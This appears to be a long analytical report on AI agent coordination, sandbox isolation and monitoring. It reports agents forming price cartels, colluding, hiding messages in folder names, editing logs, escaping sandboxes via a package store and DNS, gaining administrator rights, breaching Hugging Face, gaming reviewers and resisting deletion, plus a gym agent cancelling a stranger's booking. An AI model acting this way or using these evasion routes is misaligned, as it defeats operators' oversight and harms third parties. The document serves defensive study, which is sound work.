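One cartel is weak evidence of how often models form them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* has since reported that, in the company's internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, but Andon Labs found that the share of its emails devoted to coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

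Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. The game therefore doesn't push every model into cartels to the same degree.

The obvious check would be to run the same Arena without messages. If water still settled at $3.00, the models probably share an idea of what water should cost, and the agreement made no difference to the price. If prices fell, the messages had been keeping them high.

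### Eight simulated towns

Emergence AI, a start-up, released the results of a simulation called Emergence World 2 on 15 September 2026. The fullest press account, La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, describes eight parallel worlds with ten agents in each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix of models. The experiment lasted 16 days, but the world of Grok agents died out on the fourth day.

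The result that drew most attention concerned language. One agent began to repeat the phrase "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Others adopted it, and by the end agents had used it almost 5,000 times. The researchers could not understand about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini world, 50 per cent in the GPT world and over 40 per cent in the Claude world. The figure was nearly always below 5 per cent in the Qwen and Mistral worlds.

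*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) quotes Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, as telling *Science* that there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. It also notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.

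The company builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that after the company's first such study, in May 2026, Nitta argued that agents need a separate safety layer. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want the controls that the press accounts leave out.

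The agents certainly communicated, since the simulation gave them ways to talk, but it is less clear why their language drifted. A phrase that starts with one agent and spreads to the others seems to have been passed on by contact, though copies of one model might drift towards the same jargon anyway after talking for two weeks. The Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация* describes GPT-5.5 agents dropping grammar and shortening their messages while Gemini agents became wordy, as one would expect if each model drifted in its own way. Against that explanation, the agents in the mixed world also shared a coinage, using "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute.

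The published comparison ran only one world per model, so it can't show whether shared phrases came from the model or from agents learning from one another. Running each single-model world twice would help. If both copies of the GPT world came up with the same phrases, the model would be the likely source. If each copy developed its own, the agents were learning from one another. Neither result would show that the agents meant to hide anything, because people who work together also develop jargon that outsiders can't follow.

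Some of the more alarming behaviour can be explained without coordination. The researchers gave every agent a name, a personality, a role and a goal, and planted a false story that lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents who believed humans might end the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion. Ten agents with goals to protect may well react alike to the same threat without planning together.

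The May study came closer to shuffling the agents' partners. Claude agents had no recorded violence in a world of their own but committed intimidation and theft in a world shared with other models. This suggests that the other models' behaviour changed theirs, by example or by provocation. However, the study compared only one world of each kind, so a few repetitions could overturn the result.

### Moltbook

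Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, with people there to watch. Some of its most famous posts seemed to show agents turning against their owners, but Harlan Stewart traced the screenshots and found reason to doubt this.

*The Moltbook Illusion* went further by analysing the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals to check the site, so an agent left to itself posts in a fairly steady rhythm, which breaks when its owner prompts it. None of the six viral episodes the paper examined clearly began with an agent acting on its own, and most of those it could classify came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human intervention. Four accounts had also produced about a third of all the comments on the site, so part of the apparent crowd was a few very active scripts.

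Human direction is therefore the best-supported explanation for the famous posts, but it is harder to establish how many of the others people prompted. If an agent posts at irregular intervals, somebody probably intervened, but the timing doesn't show what they typed, and they may have asked only for a post about the weather. Regular posting doesn't prove independence either, because an owner can write a rebellious personality into the agent's standing instructions and then leave it alone. Many agents also run on the same few models, whose training data is full of stories about machines in revolt, which is another reason an agent's announcement that it is plotting is weak evidence of a plot.

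Comparing the posts with the owners' prompts would settle most individual cases. A stronger sign of emergent coordination would be a plan that started with an agent nobody had prompted, spread to agents with different owners and models, and led them to do something away from the site that none of them had done before reading about it.

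## What does a sandbox isolate, and what still passes between agents?

Agents can coordinate only if something one of them does affects another. The controls in the kettle example check for such influence after it happens, whereas a good sandbox prevents it. But engineers developed most kinds of sandbox to protect a computer from the programs that run on it. A sandbox can do that very well and still let an agent communicate with every other agent.

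Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains that the company turned to isolation partly because asking users for permission hadn't worked. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic has since let a second model make many of the decisions, but that model misses about 17 per cent of the actions the company calls overeager.

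Jaloza (2026) reports in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that Microsoft reached a similar view while building an agent for its Azure cloud service. The engineers moved control into the environment around the model because human review limited what the agent could do alone and permanent credentials made it riskier.

### From process restrictions to virtual machines

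Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, send data and start other programs. The lightest kind of sandbox makes the kernel block some of these actions. Claude Code works this way on a developer's own computer, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder, and by default it has no network access. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent when Anthropic added these limits.

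The limits are only as reliable as the kernel that applies them and whatever decides when they apply. In Claude Code, a separate process outside the sandbox makes that decision. Anthropic notes that a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run a command without the limits. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company also learned of three flaws that let material from a project folder take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

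A container gives a program its own view of the computer, with its own files, processes and network connection. Programs in different containers normally can't see one another, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. OpenAI used a fresh container for each training or test run. It reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained full administrator rights over the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but the company's outbound network controls, which were separate from the container, stopped it. That agent later got out through the package store, a service it had permission to use.

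gVisor puts an intermediary between the program and the kernel. It imitates a kernel, answering most of the program's requests itself and passing a smaller set to the real one. When Claude runs code for somebody using the claude.ai website, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, point out that administrator rights inside gVisor give an agent no such rights on the host. An attacker therefore has less of the real kernel to work on, but the protection now also depends on gVisor's own code.

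A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer, including its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, because it can't expect them to judge whether a technical command is safe. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working if an agent took over that kernel, but the other four might not.

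Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this approach "won't work". He links to a test by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded so often that the tester called for a reassessment of sandboxing. According to the passage he quotes, the problem is the amount of software that an ordinary virtual machine exposes to attack, where even display support adds something to exploit.

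Schneier's three words are broader than the evidence, since the quoted passage is about "off-the-shelf" virtual machines. MicroVMs such as Firecracker leave out most of the emulated hardware, so an attacker has less to exploit. In the comments, one of Schneier's readers quotes a tester who had an agent try to break out of Firecracker. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

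Anthropic's experience looks more reassuring. The company reports that standard hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the parts it built itself were the ones that failed. Both findings can be right, because Trail of Bits tested the isolation itself against a model with strong hacking skills, whereas Anthropic's most instructive failures involved data that left by a permitted route. An operator whose agents resemble the July agents should plan for the Trail of Bits result.

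### Files, credentials and network access

An agent sealed in a virtual machine with nothing to work on is safe but useless, so the operator has to let some information through.

File limits determine which folders an agent can see and change. Cowork shows Claude only the folders the user has chosen, and it can make them read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. This protects everything outside those folders, but it doesn't control what later happens to the files inside them. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes what the Cloud Security Alliance calls a "trust handoff", in which an agent changes a file inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside later acts on that file with greater rights than the agent has. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows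 and Managing Execution Risk* treats a ban on changing configuration files, wherever they are, as mandatory.

Operators can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, which Willison (2026) describes on his weblog, code inside the sandbox sees only a placeholder for a password. When the code sends a request to an approved address, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real password. The agent never has the real password, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the account by sending requests through the proxy.

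An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company doesn't rely on the model to protect sensitive data. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, safeguards that judge an action by what the user wants had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

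Sandboxes usually limit outgoing traffic with an egress allowlist, which names the only addresses a sandbox may contact. The list for Anthropic's Cowork had to include Anthropic's service, because the product can't run without it. Outsiders then showed the company that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account, and the allowlist didn't block the upload because the address was on it. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to do anything the address allows, and its proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

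GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) adds that an agent which takes over a service on the list also gains that service's connections. OpenAI's package store could reach the internet, so agents that controlled the store could too. GitLab, which hosts software projects, recommends that operators disable store functions that package downloads never use, limit which outside addresses the store can contact, and watch it for unusual traffic. It also recommends protecting internal services as if they faced the internet whenever an untrusted program can reach them.

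An allowlist matters even when nobody is attacking. In the demonstration by Perot and Chen, an agent took a screenshot of a website but could not display it in the chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. gVisor had worked as designed, and this picture was harmless, but one of a confidential document could have leaked the same way.

The word "sandboxed" can refer to any mixture of these layers. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software company Coder, favours a public scheme for comparing them. The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A rule that nothing enforces scores 0, and one that the agent's program can ignore scores 1. Software that an operator could reconfigure scores 2, and a kernel restriction that nobody can undo once it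 applies scores 3. Protection that is part of the structure itself scores 4.

The article argues that July would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. This is persuasive for the first message board, which needed only a shared login, but less so for the later break-ins, which used unknown flaws.

### Drawing the agents as a graph

Suppose the software company from the earlier example gives each of its three agents a microVM and no internet access, but still lets all three read and write files in the package store.

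A simple diagram shows which agents can influence each other. It has a dot for each agent and for each thing they share. Arrows run from each agent to everything it can change, and from each shared thing to every agent that reads it. One agent can influence another if the arrows lead from the first to the second, however strong their sandboxes are.

Here one arrow runs from the login agent to the store and another from the store to the billing agent, forming a one-way route from the login agent to the billing agent. Each of the three agents has one arrow to the store and one from it, so six arrows create six routes, one for each ordered pair of agents. As agents are added, the number of routes grows faster than the number of arrows. With 1,200 agents there are 2,400 arrows and 1,438,800 routes (1,200 × 1,199).

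Influence can also pass through a third agent. Suppose the library agent has no access to the store but reads a code repository that the billing agent writes to. The login agent can then influence the library agent through the store, the billing agent and the repository, even though the login and library agents share no folder or service. An administrator who only checks what each pair of agents shares will miss this route.

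Agents may share a channel that lies outside the operator's network. In a Techdirt article, Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. Any website that two agents can both edit connects them in this way, and the operator can't wipe a site that someone else runs.

In the Perot and Chen demonstration, three agents run in separate gVisor sandboxes but share a chat server, which lets them talk, and a server that runs their models. The model server can also pass information between them if anything it retains from one agent's request can affect its answer to another. Anyone who wants to separate agents has to check every service they share for this possibility.

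### Removing the connection

The table lists several changes the company could make to its store and shows whether a note left by the login agent could still reach another agent after each one.

| Change to the store | An agent running at the same time | An agent that starts after the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes |
| Agents can only read | No | No |
| A separate copy for each agent | No | Only if it gets a used copy |
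| Separate logins, same permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Separate logins, each limited to its own files | No | Only if it gets a used login |
| Wiping the store between runs | Yes | No |

Read-only access stops the agents from writing to the store directly, but something still has to fill it. If a trusted program copies finished code into the store each night, including the library agent's latest work, then the library agent can still write to the store indirectly, and its changes appear after the next nightly copy.

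Separate copies avoid this as long as nothing merges them again. They take up more storage, and somebody has to keep them up to date.

OpenAI's agents shared one login, so the store could not hide one agent's files from another. Separate logins make this possible, but only if their permissions differ. With separate logins, investigators can also see which agent wrote each file. The permissions no longer protect files if an agent gains administrator rights over the store, as agents did in June.

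Wiping a sandbox protects agents only from earlier runs, and it must remove everything that survives a run. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly start work with material from earlier sessions, such as saved memories, instruction files and shared folders. A malicious instruction in any of these takes effect again each time an agent starts. Wiping also can't take back information that has already left the sandbox. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, notes more generally that recovery tools restore files but not privacy.

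### Noninterference, the formal ideal

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave complete separation a mathematical definition in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let w be a list of everything that all the agents do to a system, in order. Now delete everything that agent A did. A does not interfere with agent B if, for every possible list w,

what B sees after w = what B sees after w with A's actions deleted

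Noninterference requires that nothing B sees can depend on whether A acted at all. It rules out any possible influence of A on B, whereas the dependence test in the kettle example only detects influence that occurred.

The original store fails because the billing agent would see a different list of contents if the login agent had not left a note there. A read-only store may fail too. Many package stores download a package when someone first requests it and then keep a copy. If the billing agent can see which packages the store already holds, the login agent's requests affect what it sees, even though neither agent can upload anything. To prevent this, the company would have to fill the store in advance and hide any record of past requests.

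Testing can't establish noninterference because the property must hold for every possible sequence of actions, and only a proof can cover them all. Such proofs exist for small systems. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues proved a version of the property for the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the seL4 kernel. The proof assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly, and it doesn't cover some covert channels. A sandbox for agents with a package store and a web proxy contains far more code than the seL4 kernel.

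Timing is particularly hard to isolate because two agents on one processor can slow each other down, which is the covert channel Lampson described. A mathematical model that omits timing can satisfy the definition even when the real machine violates it.

Operators don't usually want perfect separation. The billing agent's tests, for example, are supposed to end up in code that the other agents read. Later versions of noninterference permit influence along named routes, such as through a human reviewer, but the separation then depends on what the reviewer lets through. A more realistic aim is to remove the routes that carry a lot of information and narrow the rest, as Lampson suggested. A faint timing signal might eventually carry a message, but a channel that slow would have made teamwork on the scale seen in July much harder.

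### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI announced a new isolation design in August 2026, when parts of it were still unfinished. High-risk or untrusted model code now has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, restrict what the code can contact inside and outside the company. Further controls should stop an agent or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

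OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that its agents can still reach. High-risk work may not have any internet access, whether direct or "transitive", which in the drawing means by any route. It may use only a service that provides cached internet content, and only when a task needs it. The design assumes that an attacker may compromise any one sandbox, service or machine.

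Stronger sandbox boundaries alone would not have prevented the message boards, because agents could use them without breaking out. Preventing coordination depends most on how shared services are handled, and removing a service is a stronger remedy than hardening it. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Within days, agents were leaving messages in folder names instead of in files. The cached internet service deserves the same suspicion, because it connects agents if one agent's requests can change what another finds there.

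The new design has not ended the escapes. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes one from September, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). OpenAI caught the agent and paused training of its latest internal model. Either the new controls did not yet cover that run or they left this route open. A DNS lookup also carries information out of the sandbox, which is easy to forget because programs look up addresses constantly.

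### Instructions that travel by email

Green's main argument would apply even if no agent could escape its sandbox. A computer worm needs a payload that takes over a machine and a machine that passes the payload on. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that isolated agents in training runs left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He sees the ingredients of a worm if people's personal agents can do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. A sandbox can't remove these channels, because people use such agents to read and send messages.

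Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, although nobody has seen this happen outside a test. Anthropic encountered a small version of this problem after the February exercise, when staff posted the working malicious prompt in the company's Slack for discussion and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

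Such a worm would spread only if each hijacked agent hijacked more than one other on average. If each contacts k others, and each of those obeys with probability p, then k × p must be greater than 1. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks of this kind succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts. At that rate, each hijacked agent would have to contact more than 1,000 others. The success rate rose to 5 or 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. About 20 contacts would then be enough, but the worm would have to attack each of them 100 times.

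These calculations are rough, and other models may be much easier to hijack. Agents may also trust a message from a colleague's agent more than a page from an unknown website. If agents joined an attack as readily as those on the July board did, two contacts each would be more than enough. But those agents came from one company, and most were stuck on the same kind of task. Personal agents with different owners, models and jobs have less reason to join in.

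Green is right that isolation does not stop instructions from spreading, but it limits the harm they do. If the hijacked agent holds no credentials and can't contact unapproved addresses, an instruction to steal passwords achieves little, though an instruction to forward the message to everyone in the address book would still work.

### When the sandbox never starts

GitLab runs its coding agents inside a sandbox program that Anthropic released as open source. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if that program is missing or lacks the permissions it needs, the agent runs without a sandbox by default. The job's log records a warning, but the network rules stop applying, and the agent can contact anything that its host machine can reach. An administrator could still see an allowlist in the settings even though it isn't being enforced.

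Administrators can now make the job fail instead, but the check only looks for a command with the right name. GitLab warns that a project which supplies its own software image controls what that command does, so the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects.

GitLab chose the opposite default, which security engineers call failing closed, for the rules about which tools an agent may use. According to its *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the system that looks up those rules keeps failing.

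An incident in June 2026 suggests why a company might hesitate to do the same with its sandbox. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that a change to the default settings conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy and prevented agents from starting in projects with the default setup. Customers notice at once when a sandbox stops their work, but they may never notice that a sandbox is missing unless an agent does damage.

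### Misusing access that was properly given

An agent can also do harm without crossing any barrier. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, discusses a case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class (CoSAI (2026)). The gym's booking system did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling, and the agent cancelled a stranger's without being told to. According to its log, it tried this on the first person on the waiting list, "and it actually went through".

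A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the agent used a connection it was supposed to have. CoSAI calls this a failure of authorisation rather than containment. Containment controls whether an agent can reach the booking system, while authorisation controls what it may do there. This agent was allowed to use the cancellation function with no limit on whose booking it cancelled.

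CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, an object and a condition. The gym agent's permission might read "cancel bookings that belong to this customer, before the class begins". An agent that delegates work should pass on permissions no broader than its own. This approach requires cooperation from whoever runs the other system, since a customer can't add a missing check to a gym's software. If the other system can't express the narrower permission, CoSAI recommends refusing the action, which would have left the gym agent unable to cancel anything.

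The same gap exists inside the software company. If the billing agent needs access to the billing code to test it, no sandbox can block its bad changes while allowing its good ones.

### What isolation costs

Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine. Any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine keeps out the security software that companies install on their computers. Their security teams can retrieve logs of what Claude did, but they can't watch it live. Isolation can therefore hinder monitoring unless somebody plans for both.

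Smaller restrictions also cause problems. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* requests write access for agents to the computer's standard folder for temporary files. Models habitually use that folder, and they resorted to fragile workarounds when the sandbox blocked it. According to GitLab's current documentation, agents can now write there. CoSAI says developers can't run containers inside a gVisor sandbox, a common need in software work. Perot and Chen did run them, but had to turn on extra settings.

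Isolating an agent is harder when the test measures ability, because an agent without tools would reveal little about what the model can do. OpenAI therefore gave the agents it was testing a command line, a browser and a way to install packages. Taking tools away can also make a task impossible, like the spreadsheet task in May. A tester can avoid that by putting copies of the source documents inside the sandbox. But the more of the outside world the tester replaces with copies, the less the result shows about how the agent would behave outside the sandbox.

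### What a tested sandbox establishes

CoSAI recommends checking a sandbox before every run by confirming that forbidden network requests fail and that the file limits hold. Such a check could have exposed the mistake at Anthropic, which told Claude that its test environment had no internet access when it did. Passing the check shows that the rules are in force, but not that a determined agent couldn't bypass them, so OpenAI is developing ways for its models to attack its research environments regularly and look for weaknesses.

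Even a demanding test can mislead if it uses too few agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap. A test with a single agent will almost certainly find nothing. If the company then launches 20,000 agents that search independently, the chance that at least one finds the gap is about 86 per cent. If the agents can also leave each other notes, the others can read how to use the gap without having to find it themselves.

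A successful test therefore supports the claim that the agents tested did not reach any of the listed destinations from that sandbox, with its settings on that date, in the time they spent trying. An operator can reasonably extend this claim to later runs if the settings are unchanged and the agents are no more capable, numerous or persistent than those tested. The claim covers contact between agents only if the list of destinations included the other agents and everything the agents share.

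## How does adversarial monitoring work?

No test of a sandbox can cover every agent that will later run in it, so operators also watch what agents do inside. Ordinary monitoring looks for faults that programs don't try to hide, such as a crash or a full disk. Monitoring that allows for an agent that might hide its faults has to meet three conditions.

The agent must not be able to change the record. If the library agent keeps a log inside its own sandbox, it can delete lines from it. Many of the July agents edited or deleted logs they could reach. According to METR, this did not affect the transcripts its investigators read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those by a different mechanism.

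The monitor must also work from that record rather than from the agent's summary of it, since an agent may write its summary to please whoever judges the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during training in February, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit.

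Finally, people or models must try to defeat the monitoring before an agent does. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work. Testing also needs an opponent that tends to cheat. To study how cheating shapes a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. A monitor that catches such a model has passed a harder test than a monitor tried only on well-behaved agents.

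### Network and identity logs

Network logs record which machines contacted which others, and identity logs record which account requested what, such as a new password or administrator rights. Both can reveal an agent acting outside its task, even if it writes nothing about its reasons.

The three alerts that OpenAI describes from June and July all came from its infrastructure. A sweep of network ports triggered the first, the package store's failure triggered the second, and unusual identity requests triggered the third. OpenAI credits none of them to a monitor that read the agents' writing, although agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on agents that helped its staff write code, rather than on research runs.

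These logs are least useful when an agent communicates through a permitted route. A request to the store can look similar whether the agent is fetching a package or checking for a reply. The July agents posted messages by creating folders, and METR says this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. When agents share a login, the logs also don't show which agent made a request.

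### Tool calls

A tool call is an agent's request to its harness, such as to run a command or open a web page. Because the harness has to carry out the request, a monitor can inspect it first. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any call that needs extra permissions, and then either asks the user or blocks it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the July records, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

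A call shows the command an agent gave, but it may not show everything the command did. A program that the agent starts can keep running in the background after the call ends, and METR's automated searches had trouble tracking such programs.

### Chain of thought

Downloading a dataset may look the same whether it is research or theft, but the agent's chain of thought often reveals which it is. In July, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so it knew where its permission ended. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the work would have been much harder without the chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

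This frankness is odd, because the same agents were working hard to falsify the record of their actions. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. One agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. METR suggests that training may explain the frankness. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they may never have learned to worry about who reads them.

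The reliability of this signal therefore depends on how developers train their models. A model may learn to write reasoning that looks good if training rewards it for doing so. Anthropic discovered that misconfigured software had caused it to train on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Partly for this reason, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April 2026 and rebuilt the system. It later added a monitor to training and adapted it to avoid rewarding the model for evasion.

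A model also doesn't have to write down everything it computes, and even fluent reasoning may not name the real cause of an action.

### Messages between agents

Agents' messages can show coordination directly, as requests, replies and assignments. But a monitor must first find the channel, and agents may use several. OpenAI estimates that the main July board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication that went through the store. METR found that agents also used other parts of the store and exchanged files through outside services.

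A monitor that finds the channel may still struggle to read it. METR's copy of the main board had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Its investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. The text messages were mostly abbreviated English joined by underscores, and the investigators found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

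Matching messages to transcripts lets a monitor read a message alongside its author's reasoning. METR could usually do this. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely author.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is something that no legitimate task requires an agent to touch, such as a fake password file. If an agent touches it, the operator gets an alert with few innocent explanations. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. Tripwires catch only agents that touch them, and an agent that suspects a trap can stay away. Two agents that only exchanged notes in a package store might never set one off.

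Tripwires also raise false alarms. The July agents built their own to learn how their tasks were scored, leaving scripts that would message the board when the scorer opened a certain file. METR counted 351 messages that looked like these alerts but expects most were false positives, since agents sometimes set off their own scripts.

### A group whose members each look harmless

Suppose the software company's login agent is allowed to read customer accounts because it has to test the sign-in page. It saves some of them in the package store as test data. The library agent, which is tidying the store, compresses the folder. The billing agent is allowed to email sample invoices to an outside tester, and it attaches the compressed file to one of those emails.

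Customer data has left the company, but no single agent both read the accounts and sent the email. The three transcripts, checked separately, show only a saved test file, a compressed folder and a sample invoice. A monitor would have to follow the file through all three runs to detect the leak, and then establish whether the agents had arranged it. They coordinated if the login agent left a note asking for the file to be sent, but the leak was an accident if nobody left a note and the billing agent simply attached the wrong file.

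Counting becomes useful with more agents. Suppose the company now runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any hour of requesting a package that doesn't exist. The company should expect about ten agents an hour to make such a request. One night, 40 do so in the same hour. A check on individuals finds nothing, because no single agent has done anything unusual. But if the agents make these mistakes independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so 40 is more than nine standard deviations above the average. Something has affected many agents at once, perhaps a message telling them to try the name or the deletion of a popular package that afternoon.

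On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the agents trying it had gone quiet. METR later found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. In a single agent's transcript, a stop would look like a run that had ended. METR did not have a chance to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

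The contents of the package store were a plainer sign. The relevant part contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Excluding messages, METR estimates from a sample that more than 90 per cent of the entries related to cheating on hacking tasks and under 5 per cent looked like ordinary use. Comparing the number of entries with the number of packages the tasks needed might have raised an alarm before anybody read a transcript.

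An operator can only count the agents it can see. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries, where nobody controls the whole system. In July, OpenAI had the transcripts and Hugging Face had the traces of a break-in, but for days nobody connected them.

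### From an alert to a pause

Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, so the response to an alert matters as much as the alert.

Suppose an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs writes that it will use a password another agent has stolen. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August 2026, the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, tool actions and sequence of activity, and flags the run. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

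The two 30-minute limits mean that about an hour could pass between the monitor's flag and the pause, even if everybody meets both. That is long compared with the time agents took to join the July board, but short compared with the attack on Hugging Face.

The second limit also changes what staff have to prove. Under the new rule, the responders who traced the June alert to a message board should have paused the run, because the alert was plainly not false. The rule still relies on somebody answering the page. OpenAI was working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody does. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in early September the company told two members of Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

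Anthropic involves a human only after an automated system has acted. Since the summer's incidents, a classifier (a model that sorts behaviour into categories) has monitored its internal cyber evaluations as they run. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A flagged agent therefore can't continue for half an hour before being stopped. However, a mistaken flag ends a legitimate test, and much legitimate work in a hacking evaluation looks like an attack. Any misbehaviour the classifier misses also goes ahead immediately.

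Anthropic therefore checks finished transcripts as well. Its review of recent internal evaluations found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, though models had used several misconfigurations. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously. These organisations must tell the monitor what the exercise permits and end any run that goes beyond that. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended.

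People can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. Those warnings were about training tasks rather than agents, but OpenAI's rule could fail in the same way because it also lets staff continue once they have decided that an alert is false.

### Would today's monitor have stopped the July attack?

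OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". OpenAI's report gives no test results to support this claim, and METR did not examine the safeguards.

The timing makes it plausible that a monitor could have raised an alert more than a day before agents first got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, which happened at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Such an alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been exchanging messages through the rebuilt store for over 36 hours and had first reached the internet more than 52 hours earlier. They often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it had plenty to find.

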